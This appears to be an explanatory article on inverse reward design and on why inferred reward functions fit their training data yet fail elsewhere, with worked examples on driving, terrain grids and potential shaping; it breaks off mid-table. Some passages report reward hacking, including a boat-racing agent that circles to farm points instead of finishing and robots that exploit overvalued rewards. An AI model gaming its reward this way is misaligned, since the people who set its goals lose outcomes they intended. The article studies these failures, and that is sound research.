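# Inverse reward design and the overfitting of inferred reward functions

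## What does it mean to infer a reward function that fits but does not generalise?

Reward inference is the branch of machine learning that tries to work out what people want from what they do, write or prefer. Its output is a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number. An agent, such as a robot, a route planner or a language model, then tries to maximise that number over time. The usual problem is that many different reward functions fit the same evidence but differ in situations the evidence doesn't cover. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) extended this problem to rewards that engineers write by hand. It treats even a complete, explicit reward as only evidence of what its designer wants, and as good evidence only for the environments the designer had in mind.

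A state is the agent's situation at one moment, such as the stretch of road a driver is on. An action is a choice available in that state, such as turning left. The dynamics are the probabilities of each possible next state, given the current state and action. On a road network the next state is almost certain, since a left turn leads to the street on the left, but a robot arm may slip. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

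Much of the work on reward inference does not give every state its own free number. It describes states by features, which are measurable properties such as travel time or the number of turns, and makes the reward a weighted sum of them:

reward = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

The weights in a reward function set the trade-offs between its features. If a minute of travel has weight −1 and a traffic light has weight −0.5, a driver with that reward would accept up to two extra lights to save a minute. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng used driving as their example of a task where such trade-offs may be hard to write down exactly.

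In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) inferred a reward function from GPS data collected from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over twelve weeks. They described each route by 22 features, which were the miles driven on each class of road and the number of each kind of turn or crossing. They then learned one set of weights for all the drivers from a fifth of the usable trips. On the remaining trips, the model's most likely route shared an average of 79% of its distance with the route the driver had taken, compared with 72% for a model that always predicted the fastest route.

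### Demonstrations, written rewards and comparisons

The taxi trips are demonstrations, the oldest of the three kinds of evidence that matter here. Inferring a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ng and Russell defined it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

Inverse reward design (IRD) treats the reward an engineer wrote, called the proxy reward, as evidence about the true reward. The true reward captures what the engineer wants, and nobody observes it directly. IRD infers it from the proxy reward and the environment the engineer wrote that proxy for.

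Most chatbots are trained using human comparisons. A person picks the better of two responses from a language model, and a neural network called a reward model learns from many such picks to score new responses. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat this as a form of IRL and say it is popular because people find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

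To get from any of these to a reward, a method needs a behavioural model, an assumed link between what people want and what they do. People make mistakes, so the common assumption is that they choose better options more often, though not always. In the noisy-choice model, an option's probability grows with the exponential of its value:

P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

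β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the best. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that this formula covers all three kinds of evidence once the set of options is clear. For a demonstration, the options are all the routes the driver could have taken. For a written reward, they are all the rewards the engineer could have written, each valued by the behaviour it would produce.

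For a comparison there are only two options, and with β = 1 the formula shrinks to the Bradley-Terry model, named after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) ÷ (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) is the reward of A. The probability of each choice depends only on the gap between the two rewards. A gap of zero gives even odds, while a gap of one gives the higher-reward option a 73% chance of being chosen, and a gap of two gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward function to make the observed choices as probable as possible. "Fit" measures only how probable the reward function makes those choices, so it doesn't depend on choices that nobody observed.

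### Ten trips on the riverside road

Suppose a driver can take a riverside road or a main road to work, and takes the riverside road on all ten trips. The riverside road is faster, has fewer traffic lights and runs along the water, so the driver may care about speed, the lights or the view. A fourth, odder possibility is a reward function that gives a bonus for taking this road on these ten dates and zero for everything else.

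If each of the four reward functions scores the riverside road two points above the main road, with β = 1, each gives the observed choice a probability of 88% per trip and 28% for the whole run of ten. The four therefore fit equally well. Doubling or tripling the bonus improves the fit of all four by the same amount, and a large enough bonus brings it arbitrarily close to perfect.

The driver now moves to a town with a fast motorway, a ring road without lights and a slow harbour road with a fine view. The speed reward is highest on the motorway, the lights reward on the ring road and the view reward on the harbour road. The reward for driving one road on ten particular dates is zero for all three, so it gives no basis for choosing between them. The problem can also arise without a move. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of how researchers model route choice, Tran, Bui and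 Mai (2026) warn that a reward can reproduce today's trips and still give no credible prediction once a road closes or a toll is introduced.

An overly detailed reward gives definite values to distinctions that the training context never tested. Researchers more often use the terms reward misidentification, misspecification or overfitting. The ten-dates reward is the extreme case, but the speed reward is also overly detailed if a planner adopts it from these ten trips alone, because speed and the view never conflicted on any of them. Even a short, sensible-looking formula is overly detailed if it specifies more than the evidence supports.

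*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), a paper by Google researchers, describes a full-scale reward close to the "this road" reward. It has 360 million parameters, including a separate adjustable value for every link in the road graph. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a route as private property because of a gate that is never closed, and training on drivers' trips corrected for this through the gated stretch's separate value. Across nine test cities, adding link-by-link values to a neural network raised the share of car trips that the planner matched exactly from 46% to 50%.

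But the researchers split their trips into training and evaluation sets by date, so both sets covered the same road network. A reward function can score well on such a test by fitting those particular roads, and the test cannot show whether it would work elsewhere. When the researchers used one region's reward function in another region, performance dropped. They interpreted the drop as a sign of local preferences, which is plausible, but the same drop would occur if the reward functions had fit quirks of the local road network.

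*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines generalisation as extrapolation to states and actions that the demonstrations did not contain, and lists withholding some demonstrations as one way to measure it. Withheld demonstrations usually come from the same source as the rest and have the same gaps, so this test can miss failures in situations that none of the demonstrations cover.

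### Untested features, coincident features and fitted noise

Some parts of a reward fail because the data never tested them. None of the ten trips involved a toll, so any weight on tolls would fit them. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a person teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. Later the robot keeps the cup upright but goes uncomfortably close to the laptop.

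Merker and colleagues capture this by giving each feature in the noisy-choice model its own β, which measures how carefully the demonstrator attended to it. When a feature's β is near zero, the demonstrations are about equally probable whatever its weight, so the robot cannot tell whether the person does not care about the laptop or was busy with the cup. Objects absent from training raise a cruder version of the same problem. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) point out in *GIFT* that a reward trained on scenes with a paintbrush may assign arbitrary values to scenes with modelling clay, even if both serve as art supplies.

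An inferred reward can also fail to generalise because features varied together in the data. Speed, few lights and the view all varied in the driver's data, but they varied together because the main road lacked all three. Amin and colleagues describe a robot that watches people keep coffee away from a laptop and learns to avoid laptops, when the people meant to keep liquids away from electronics. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports another example, in a simulated robot that feeds a patient. Nearly all the training runs brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front, so distance to the mouth was correlated with the signed difference in position, which keeps falling, below zero, as the spoon passes the mouth. The learned reward relied on the signed difference, and by that measure a spoon behind the patient's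 head is better than one in the mouth.

Noise is harmful when a method fits it as if it were signal. Suppose that on an eleventh trip the driver misses the turning and ends up on the main road. A reward for speed can give the full record of eleven trips a probability of at most about 3.5%. A reward that depends on the date can treat the mistake as a preference, adding a bonus for the main road on that one day, and bring the probability close to 100%.

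Flexible models trained on little data are the most at risk of overfitting. In one test, *Beyond Pixels* (2026), a robotics paper on learning rewards from as few as five demonstrations, replaces a compact symbolic formula with a neural network that receives the same inputs. The score for telling good behaviour from bad in familiar scenes fell from 0.80 to 0.60, and the score for ranking behaviour in unfamiliar scenes fell from 0.57 to 0.52. The drop in familiar scenes suggests that the network fitted noise, because relying on an untested feature or a coincidence does little harm while the scenes stay the same.

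More data of the same kind reduces only the errors caused by noise. With a fixed list of features, a hundred more commutes will average out the occasional missed turning. A reward keyed to dates could keep memorising trips, but each new trip would show how poorly it predicts, because it gives that trip even odds in advance while the speed reward gives the riverside road about 91%. The same hundred commutes still contain no tolls and never separate speed from the view. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) states formally that even unlimited feedback in one environment may fail to determine the reward that an agent needs in another.

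The rule has two exceptions. Errors that everybody makes in the same direction do not average out, however many people contribute. And when features coincide only partially, a large enough sample may contain cases that separate them. It would be unwise to count on this, since Tien and colleagues trained on 52,326 comparisons and the spoon still ended up behind the head.

### Why the error costs more in a reward than in a classifier

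Every learned model is wrong on some inputs. A classifier, such as a program that labels photographs, does not choose which inputs it receives. If it mislabels one photograph in a thousand, it will keep mislabelling about one in a thousand as long as the mix of photographs stays the same.

An agent, unlike a classifier, picks its own inputs. Suppose a planner ranks a thousand routes using a reward that is accurate on 999 of them but greatly overvalues one. That reward would be excellent by a classifier's standard, but the planner takes the overvalued route every time because it has the highest score. Undervaluing a good route does much less harm, because the planner then takes the next best one. Optimisation therefore selects for overestimates, most strongly in places that people rarely or never visited, where the data did least to correct the reward.

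In the feeding robot task, the learned reward ranked 97.6% of held-out comparisons correctly. Tien and colleagues then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one. The policy trained on the true reward fed the patient successfully in 99% of attempts, compared with 60% for the policy trained on the learned reward. The fault lay in the learned reward rather than the training procedure, since the learned reward gave the worse policy more than twice the score of the better one (277 against 124).

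An agent's search can exploit rewards written by people too. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and hitting other boats. It scored about 20% above the human average without needing to finish the race. Clark and Amodei expected that learned rewards might have a hazard of their own, because a neural network can contain "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no reasonable goal.

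The harm caused by a reward function that fits but does not generalise depends on how many options the agent can choose from. A planner that only re-ranks routes people already drive will find few options that the reward function overvalues, and most of those will be covered by the data. A robot arm that can move anywhere within reach has many more overvalued options available, at most a few of which anyone has demonstrated.

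## How does inverse reward design interpret a written reward function?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain their proposal with a story about an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to encounter lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that rewards it for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot behaves well wherever she tries it. When it later encounters lava, to which her reward function assigns no sensible value, it may drive through.

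IRD changes what the robot infers from Alice's reward function, not the function itself. Her test ground had no lava, so a reward function with a heavy lava penalty would have produced exactly the same driving there. Her choice therefore provides some information about grass but none about lava. A robot with a description of the test ground can work out which parts of the reward to trust.

### From designing a reward to inferring one

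In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) framed the reward design problem in terms of evolution. Animals have built-in rewards, such as those for eating, because these helped their ancestors reproduce. Singh and colleagues asked which built-in reward would serve an agent best. Their version of the problem has a learning agent, a set of candidate reward functions, a range of environments, and a fitness function that scores the agent's whole history. The best reward function is the one that leads to the highest average fitness across the environments.

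That reward function can differ from the fitness function. One simulation placed an agent on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step it was not hungry. Drinking did not directly raise fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best purely fitness-based reward included a penalty for thirst. The agent had to learn by trial and error within a limited lifetime, and the penalty pushed it towards the water.

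In that work, the agent is limited, and a reward that differs from the real goal compensates for the agent's weaknesses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the designer as limited. The proxy reward differs from the true reward because people make mistakes when they write rewards.

Their reward design problem has four parts:

- the true reward, which the designer has in mind but cannot write down exactly
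- a world model, meaning an environment's states, actions and dynamics without any rewards
- the set of proxy rewards that the designer could write
- an agent model, which gives the robot's likely behaviour for any proxy and world model

The designer looks for the proxy that leads the agent to earn the most true reward in the world model. IRD reverses this problem: given the world model, the set of possible proxies, the agent model and the proxy that the designer wrote, the robot must infer the true reward from a set of candidates. The world model describes the training environment, for which the designer wrote the proxy, but the robot may now be working in a quite different one.

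Hadfield-Menell and colleagues connect the proxy to the true reward by assuming that designers are more likely to write a proxy the more true reward the robot earns by following it in the training environment. They do not assume that the proxy's values resemble the true ones, or that the proxy works in other environments.

### The likelihood and the posterior

For each candidate true reward, the model gives the probability that the designer would have written a particular proxy:

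P(proxy | true reward) = exp(β × V(proxy)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × V(p)) over every proxy p that the designer could have written

V(proxy) is the average true reward the robot would collect by following that proxy in the training environment. The designer's choice of proxy follows the noisy-choice model from the previous section, with reward functions as the options. If the true reward is a weighted sum of features, V is simple to calculate once the robot's behaviour is known. Each feature's average total along the robot's route, such as the number of grass cells crossed, is multiplied by that feature's true weight, and the results are added.

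Here β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards for the training environment. Jeon and colleagues justify this formula, the noisy-choice model, as the distribution that adds the fewest assumptions when all we know about a person is that their choices fall short of the best possible reward by a certain average amount. A larger shortfall means a smaller β.

Bayes' rule turns the likelihood around:

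P(true reward | proxy) = P(proxy | true reward) × P(true reward) ÷ the same product summed over all the candidates

P(true reward) is the prior, the probability of each candidate before the robot sees the proxy. The result is the posterior, the probability of each candidate after the robot takes the proxy into account.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the designer expects some randomness from the robot, so V averages over many routes. The example below omits this randomness, so the robot always takes the route with the highest reward.

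### A worked example with no lava in training

Suppose each cell of a map is dirt, grass or lava, and a reward function gives a weight to each, in that order. There are three candidates for the true reward, and the designer could have written any of the same three as the proxy:

- A: (−1, −3, 0)
- B: (−1, −3, −7)
- C: (−1, −1, 0)

A and B differ only on lava. Under C, grass is no worse than dirt. The training map has two routes to the target. The short one crosses two dirt cells and two grass cells, and the detour crosses six dirt cells.

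Under A, the short route is worth −2 − 6 = −8 and the detour −6, so the robot takes the detour. B gives the same two totals because neither route touches lava. Under C, the short route is worth −4 and the detour −6, so the robot cuts across the grass.

The designer writes A. With β = 1 and a prior of one third for each candidate, the calculation gives:

| True reward | Value of the detour (follows from writing A or B) | Value of the short route (follows from writing C) | Probability of writing A | Posterior |
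|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | −8 | 0.468 | 0.449 |
| B | −6 | −8 | 0.468 | 0.449 |
| C | −6 | −4 | 0.107 | 0.102 |

For example, a designer whose true reward is C would write A with probability exp(−6) ÷ (exp(−6) + exp(−6) + exp(−4)), which is 0.107. The designer loses two points by writing A instead of C, so this mistake is unlikely but possible.

The proxy gives the robot some information about grass, since C has fallen from 33% to 10%, but it does not separate A from B at all. Trusting the designer more does not change this, because A and B stay equal however large β becomes. With β = 2, for example, C falls to just under 2%, while A and B rise to 49% each.

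The posterior would also be the same if the designer had written B, because A and B produce the same behaviour on the training map. A −7 that the designer deliberately wrote for lava would therefore not change the posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues intend this, because they think rewards that lead to similar training behaviour should count as equally likely whichever one the designer wrote. This is reasonable for numbers that a designer never thought about or that a learned component filled in by accident, but it discards useful evidence when the penalty is deliberate. The remedy within IRD is to include lava in the description of the training environment whenever the designer had lava in mind.

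### Why the sum over proxies is needed, and why it is hard

In the example, the detour is worth −6 under all three candidates, so the likelihood formula has the same numerator for each, and only the sum in the denominator differs. C gets a lower likelihood because a designer who wanted C could have written a better reward function.

Leaving out the sum can reverse the conclusion. Suppose both training routes also begin with one grass cell that the robot cannot avoid. This cell doesn't affect the choice between the routes, so the full formula gives the same posterior as before. But the detour is now worth −9 under A and B and −7 under C. A robot that ignored the sum would assign C a probability of 79% because C gives a smaller penalty for a cell that every route crosses.

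Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general case. Adding the same amount of any feature to every route multiplies the numerator and every term in the sum by the same factor, which cancels.

The sum has three terms when there are three possible proxies. If the weights are continuous, there are infinitely many proxies, so the sum becomes an integral. For each proxy, the robot has to solve a planning problem to find out how it would behave under it.

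Statisticians call such posteriors doubly intractable. *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions* (Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay, 2012) explains the term. The usual way to explore a complicated posterior is to move at random from one candidate to another, comparing two at a time. Any constant that all the candidates share cancels from the comparison, but the sum in the likelihood is different for each candidate and does not cancel. The posterior is doubly intractable because the method would have to run forever to be exact, and each step requires a calculation that nobody can carry out.

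A finite list of proxies makes the exact calculation possible, but it still takes a lot of computation. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation by solving the planning problem once for each proxy, storing the resulting routes, and reusing them for every candidate true reward. Even so, they had to cut their candidates from a million to ten thousand to run exact IRD with every candidate as a possible proxy.

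### Two approximations

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first approximate the sum by sampling. They draw a limited number of proxies, work out the robot's behaviour under each, and add up only their terms. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) uses the same idea, averaging exp(β × V) over randomly drawn sets of weights.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it helped to add the candidate itself to the sample each time. The terrain example suggests why. If the sample contained only A and B, the robot would never consider the short route, and all three candidates would stay at one third. C becomes less likely only when the sum includes the better behaviour that C would have produced. Random draws can easily miss the behaviour that best suits a particular candidate, which makes that candidate look more probable than it should.

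Their other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over routes. With a uniform prior, the posterior becomes proportional to

[exp(reward of the observed behaviour) ÷ the sum of exp(reward) over all possible routes]^β

Here the observed behaviour is what the robot does in the training environment when it follows the designer's proxy, and "reward" means reward under the candidate being assessed. The fraction in brackets is the probability that Ziebart and colleagues assign to a demonstrated route in maximum-entropy IRL. The probabilities of independent demonstrations multiply, so raising the fraction to the power β is the same as observing that behaviour β times.

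IRD then has the robot solve the training environment with the proxy, record the average features of its own behaviour, and run ordinary IRL as though an expert had provided β demonstrations with those features. With β = 20, the written reward counts as much as twenty demonstrations. The robot doesn't have to plan separately for every possible proxy, because Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm adds up the contributions of all routes step by step, backwards from the end, without listing them.

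On the terrain example, the approximation gives A and B about 0.468 each and C about 0.063, while the exact formula gives C about 0.102. The exact value is higher because two of the three possible proxies lead to the detour. A careless designer who wanted C could therefore have ended up with the detour in two ways, so it is weaker evidence against C. The approximation counts the detour only once. If the designer could have written only A or C, the exact formula would also give C about 0.063.

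The exact posterior depends on rewards that the designer could have written but did not. Engineers rarely keep a list of these, so someone has to make one up. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about the person's options can make the inference worse for any kind of feedback that leaves those options implicit. The IRL version doesn't need a list of proxies, but it treats the engineer as if they had demonstrated the behavior by driving the robot, when they only wrote a reward function.

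The approximation also shows how much IRD has in common with IRL, since both infer a reward from behaviour in one environment. With IRD, an engineer can supply that behaviour without being able to demonstrate it, which is useful for a robot arm with seven joints. But neither method can recover a preference that the behaviour never expressed.

### Rewards as remarks

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare IRD to how people interpret each other's words. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are. The sentence would still be true if all of them were red, but a speaker who meant that would have said "all". Linguists call this kind of inference pragmatic, because it depends on the context and on what else the speaker could have said.

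Probabilistic models of pragmatics start with an imaginary literal listener, who takes words at face value. A speaker chooses words for their effect on that listener, and a pragmatic listener infers from the words what the speaker probably meant. In IRD, the literal listener is a robot that simply maximises the proxy. The designer is the speaker, who chooses a proxy based on the behaviour it will cause in that robot, and the robot running IRD is the pragmatic listener.

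The pragmatic robot often infers less than the literal meaning of a reward function, unlike the listener in the apple sentence, who infers more. Taken literally, reward A gives no penalty for lava. The robot doesn't conclude that lava is harmless, because the designer had no reason to care how A scored it.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, turned the comparison into a model of language. In it, an expert helps a novice pick mushrooms, either by pointing to a particular mushroom (an instruction) or by giving the value of a feature, such as "blue is bad" (a description). The expert may care only about the current patch or also about many future ones. In simulations with nine mushrooms and six features, experts who considered only one patch often gave instructions, or exaggerated descriptions that happened to work there. Experts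 who considered more than two patches used only descriptions.

Sumers and colleagues' listener performs IRD when it knows how many patches the expert has in mind. When it did not know, and assumed a longer series although the expert meant only the current patch, it inferred too much from the remark and did worse on later patches than a listener that took the remark literally. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) describes this as a risk of overfitting. The listener largely avoided the problem by treating the number of patches as unknown and inferring it together with the reward, which led to more cautious conclusions. The paper also reports an experiment with human participants, in which the model of the speaker predicted people's behaviour and the pragmatic listener recovered their reward functions.

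The version of IRD described here assumes that Alice writes her proxy for a robot that will take it literally. If she knew that the robot would interpret it, she might write something else, such as a reward chosen to be informative. An earlier paper, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), reports a similar effect with demonstrations. An expert who simply performs the task well is generally not the best teacher for a robot that learns by IRL. On one of the paper's maps, the expert drove to a single high-reward spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anything else, while a demonstration designed to teach visited both high-reward spots.

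### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD on randomly generated grid maps called Lavaland. The robot moves one cell at a time in one of four directions. Its true reward favours reaching the target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava.

"Inverse Reward Design" compared a robot that maximised the proxy reward literally with robots that used each of the two approximations to inverse reward design (IRD). The IRD robots sampled reward functions from the posterior and planned for the worst case among them. The experiment measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell on the test map.

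One set-up examined side effects, meaning harm that a designer failed to rule out. The robot had a separate feature for each of the four terrains, including lava, but the training map contained no lava. The lava weight had no effect on the robot's behaviour in training, so the posterior left it uncertain.

Another set-up imitated reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way that the designer did not intend. Two sensors each classified cells as dirt, grass or target, and they always agreed on the training map. On the test map, one sensor classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. A robot that literally followed a proxy reward based on the first sensor would drive to the lava. The posterior gave equal weight to a reward function based on the other sensor, so the cautious IRD robot headed for a cell that both sensors classified as the target. IRD thus handles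 the coincident-features problem from the previous section by keeping both reward functions as possibilities.

Both set-ups are generous to the robot. A designer who forgot about lava would hardly have built a lava detector. In the two harder set-ups, the robot saw each cell only as a list of 50 numbers, drawn from a different bell-shaped distribution for each terrain. The designer had in mind a reward of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and turned it into a proxy in one of two ways:

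- **Raw observations.** The designer sampled 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target cells and fitted a linear formula from the 50 numbers to the reward.
- **Classifier outputs.** The designer trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and attached the three rewards to the labels.

In neither case did the designer tell the robot that lava existed.

IRD reduced the share of runs that hit lava in both of the simpler set-ups, and the results with raw observations were much the same. Many different sets of 50 weights lead to the same routes over dirt and grass but give lava different rewards, so the posterior was uncertain about lava even though no feature represented it. The paper shows the rates in bar charts and does not state the percentages in its text.

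Classifier outputs were much harder for every method. The classifier had to give each lava cell one of its three labels. With several lava cells on a map, there was a fair chance that at least one was labelled "target", which gave the literal robot a reason to drive there. IRD also did worse, because the classifier made the designer's proxy a nonlinear function of the 50 numbers. The inference had to find linear weights that explained the behaviour and also determine how uncertain those weights were. With raw observations, the proxy was already linear, so finding the weights was much easier.

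This result matters in practice because attaching a reward to a trained classifier's output is closer to how engineers build such systems than applying a linear formula to sensor readings. Errors are also hardest to see in this setup, because the difference between lava and ordinary ground is lost in the classifier, before its output reaches the reward function.

The experiments support the inference better than they support its use as a safety measure. Counting lava cells rewards only caution, so a robot that never left its starting cell would get a perfect score. Before the full experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared several planning methods on the side-effects and two-sensor set-ups and kept the one that worked best, which makes the good results on those two set-ups less surprising. No person wrote any of the proxies. The program picked them at random in the two simpler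 set-ups, and the researchers fixed their values in advance in the harder ones. The results therefore do not show whether engineers make mistakes in the way the likelihood formula assumes.

### What the inference takes for granted

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their method. It handles only linear rewards, which are weighted sums of features, and it can find the true reward only if the candidates include it or something close to it. Their example describes terrain by its colour. On their maps the target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red, and a screen makes yellow by adding red to green. In a weighted sum of red, green and blue, yellow therefore has the value of red plus the value of green. If lava and grass both have negative values, the target's value must be lower than either.

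In such a case the posterior does not reveal the problem, because its probabilities add up to one over whatever candidates the researcher supplied. If lava in the terrain example were actually worth +5, the robot would still divide its belief among A, B and C, none of which gives lava a positive value.

The model of the designer's mistakes is also simple. It treats errors as random slips that are rarer the more they hurt performance in the training environment. But real designers may share habits, such as rewarding what is easy to measure, that push every proxy in the same direction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned to study such systematic errors and to test their models with people. Jeon and colleagues point out that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than one a designer could have written by hand.

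Designers rarely write a reward function in one go. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a cycle in which the designer writes a reward, finds an environment where it fails, and revises it. IRD uses only the version it receives, although rejected drafts are also evidence because they show behaviour the designer did not want.

Planning is the main obstacle to using IRD on larger problems. Both approximations require the robot to solve its training environment explicitly, which is easy on a small grid but takes a great deal of computation for a robot that works from camera images. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this step a bottleneck and suggest using approximate planners to avoid it.

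The method also relies on an accurate description of the training environment, and a small error in that description can undo the benefit. In the terrain example, the robot might wrongly believe that the training map offered a third route, over two dirt cells and one lava cell. Under A, this route is worth −2, the best of the three, so the robot would conclude that the designer was content to see it drive over lava. The posterior for B, the only candidate that penalises lava, would fall from 45% to 4%, while A and C would rise to 48% each. The robot would then be almost certain that lava is harmless, even though the designer wrote the same reward as before.

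The opposite error is less dangerous but still wasteful. If the designer tested the robot on maps with lava but the robot has no record of them, it will ignore a lava penalty that the designer chose carefully. Such a record is easy to keep for a simulator with a fixed list of maps, but much harder when the designer also imagined situations, because only the designer knows what they were.

Even with a perfect record, the prior alone determines the relative probabilities of rewards that the training environment never separated. A and B ended up equally probable in the example only because they started that way. If the prior had made A nine times as probable as B, A would still have been nine times as probable in the posterior, and the robot would have been fairly confident, without any evidence, that lava is harmless.

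Mindermann and colleagues give the example of Alice, who wants a program to buy her plane tickets. At first she penalises only the price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, and it picks the $7 non-stop flight that she wanted. She would also pay $3 to avoid flying overnight, but the program never wrongly chose an overnight flight, so she never thought to penalise it. IRD correctly infers that her reward function provides little information about her preference on overnight flights. It cannot infer that she dislikes them, and neither could a person who knew only that she avoids stops.

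That knowledge has to come from new evidence. Mindermann and colleagues ask Alice to choose between reward functions that would lead an agent to buy different flights, while Ratner and colleagues have the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, a 2025 paper, instead starts from the hand-written proxy and corrects the proxy where it gives too much reward, using people's comparisons of the resulting behaviour.

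## Why does behaviour in one environment leave the reward undetermined?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and inverse reward design (IRD) from a written reward, but both learn only about the training environment. IRD usually has less evidence. Enough demonstrations let an IRL method estimate how often a person takes each action in each state, while an IRD robot has only one written reward. This is why reward C, which treats grass like dirt, kept a probability of 10% in the terrain example. If ten designers with the same aim had each written a reward for that map, C's probability would almost certainly have become negligible, but rewards A and B, which differ only on lava, would still have been equally probable.

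### The feasible set

A reward function that gives every state and action the same number is the least informative explanation of any behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) point out in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such a constant reward makes every policy optimal, because all policies earn the same total. This assumes that the agent cannot end the task early. If it can, a constant reward of −1 per step favours finishing quickly.

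An observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions, a general problem that Ng and Russell called degeneracy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* suggests choosing the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from worse ones. This rule excludes constant rewards, which don't separate policies at all, but it adds no evidence about which of the remaining rewards is true.

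The feasible set contains every reward function consistent with the observed behaviour under a given model of how people choose. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes this set for three common models. In the optimality model, a person always takes one of the best actions. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the person follows the noisy-choice formula at every step, and an action's value is the total reward they could expect by taking it and acting perfectly afterwards. In the maximum causal entropy model, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the last model with a traveller who takes a direct train rather than a slightly faster route with connections,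 because missing a connection would have serious consequences.

Under all three models the feasible set is unbounded, so it contains rewards with arbitrarily large values. Lazzati and Metelli also stress that rewards in the set can lead to different policies in a new environment. *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines the feasible set for any kind of feedback about a reward, not just demonstrations, and this would include a written reward function.

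A driver who sometimes takes a worse road can reveal more about the reward than one who always takes the best road. Perfect choices show only which road is best. If the driver takes a road less often the worse it is, how often they take each road also shows how much worse it is. Under a constant reward, this driver would take every road equally often, so a clear preference for one road rules that reward out.

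Skalse and Abate worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains when the policy is fully known. Under the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models, two rewards produce the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping, outcome redistribution or both. Under the optimality model the feasible set is larger, because any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal leaves the policy unchanged.

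If the behavioural model is right, this ambiguity can cause harm only when the agent uses the reward outside the training environment. Under either noisy model, every feasible reward ranks all policies in the training environment in the same order as the true reward does. Under the optimality model, the agent can at least recover an optimal policy there if the demonstrations reveal every optimal action.

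### Potential shaping

Most models of sequential behaviour discount future rewards. With a discount factor γ (gamma) of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value and a reward two steps away for 81%.

Potential shaping assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s. It then changes the reward for every move from a state s to a next state s′:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

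The agent's reward increases by γ × Φ(s′) when it enters a state s′ and decreases by Φ(s′) when it leaves. The decrease comes one step later, so discounting multiplies it by γ, and the two changes cancel.

Suppose a driver can go from home to the office directly, for a reward of 5, or stop at a café on the way, for a reward of 2 on each leg. With γ = 0.9, the café route is worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, so the driver goes directly. Now give the café a potential of 100, and home and the office a potential of zero:

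| Reward function | Home to café | Café to office | Café route with γ = 0.9 | Café route with γ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Shaped | 92 | −98 | 3.8 | 8.7 |

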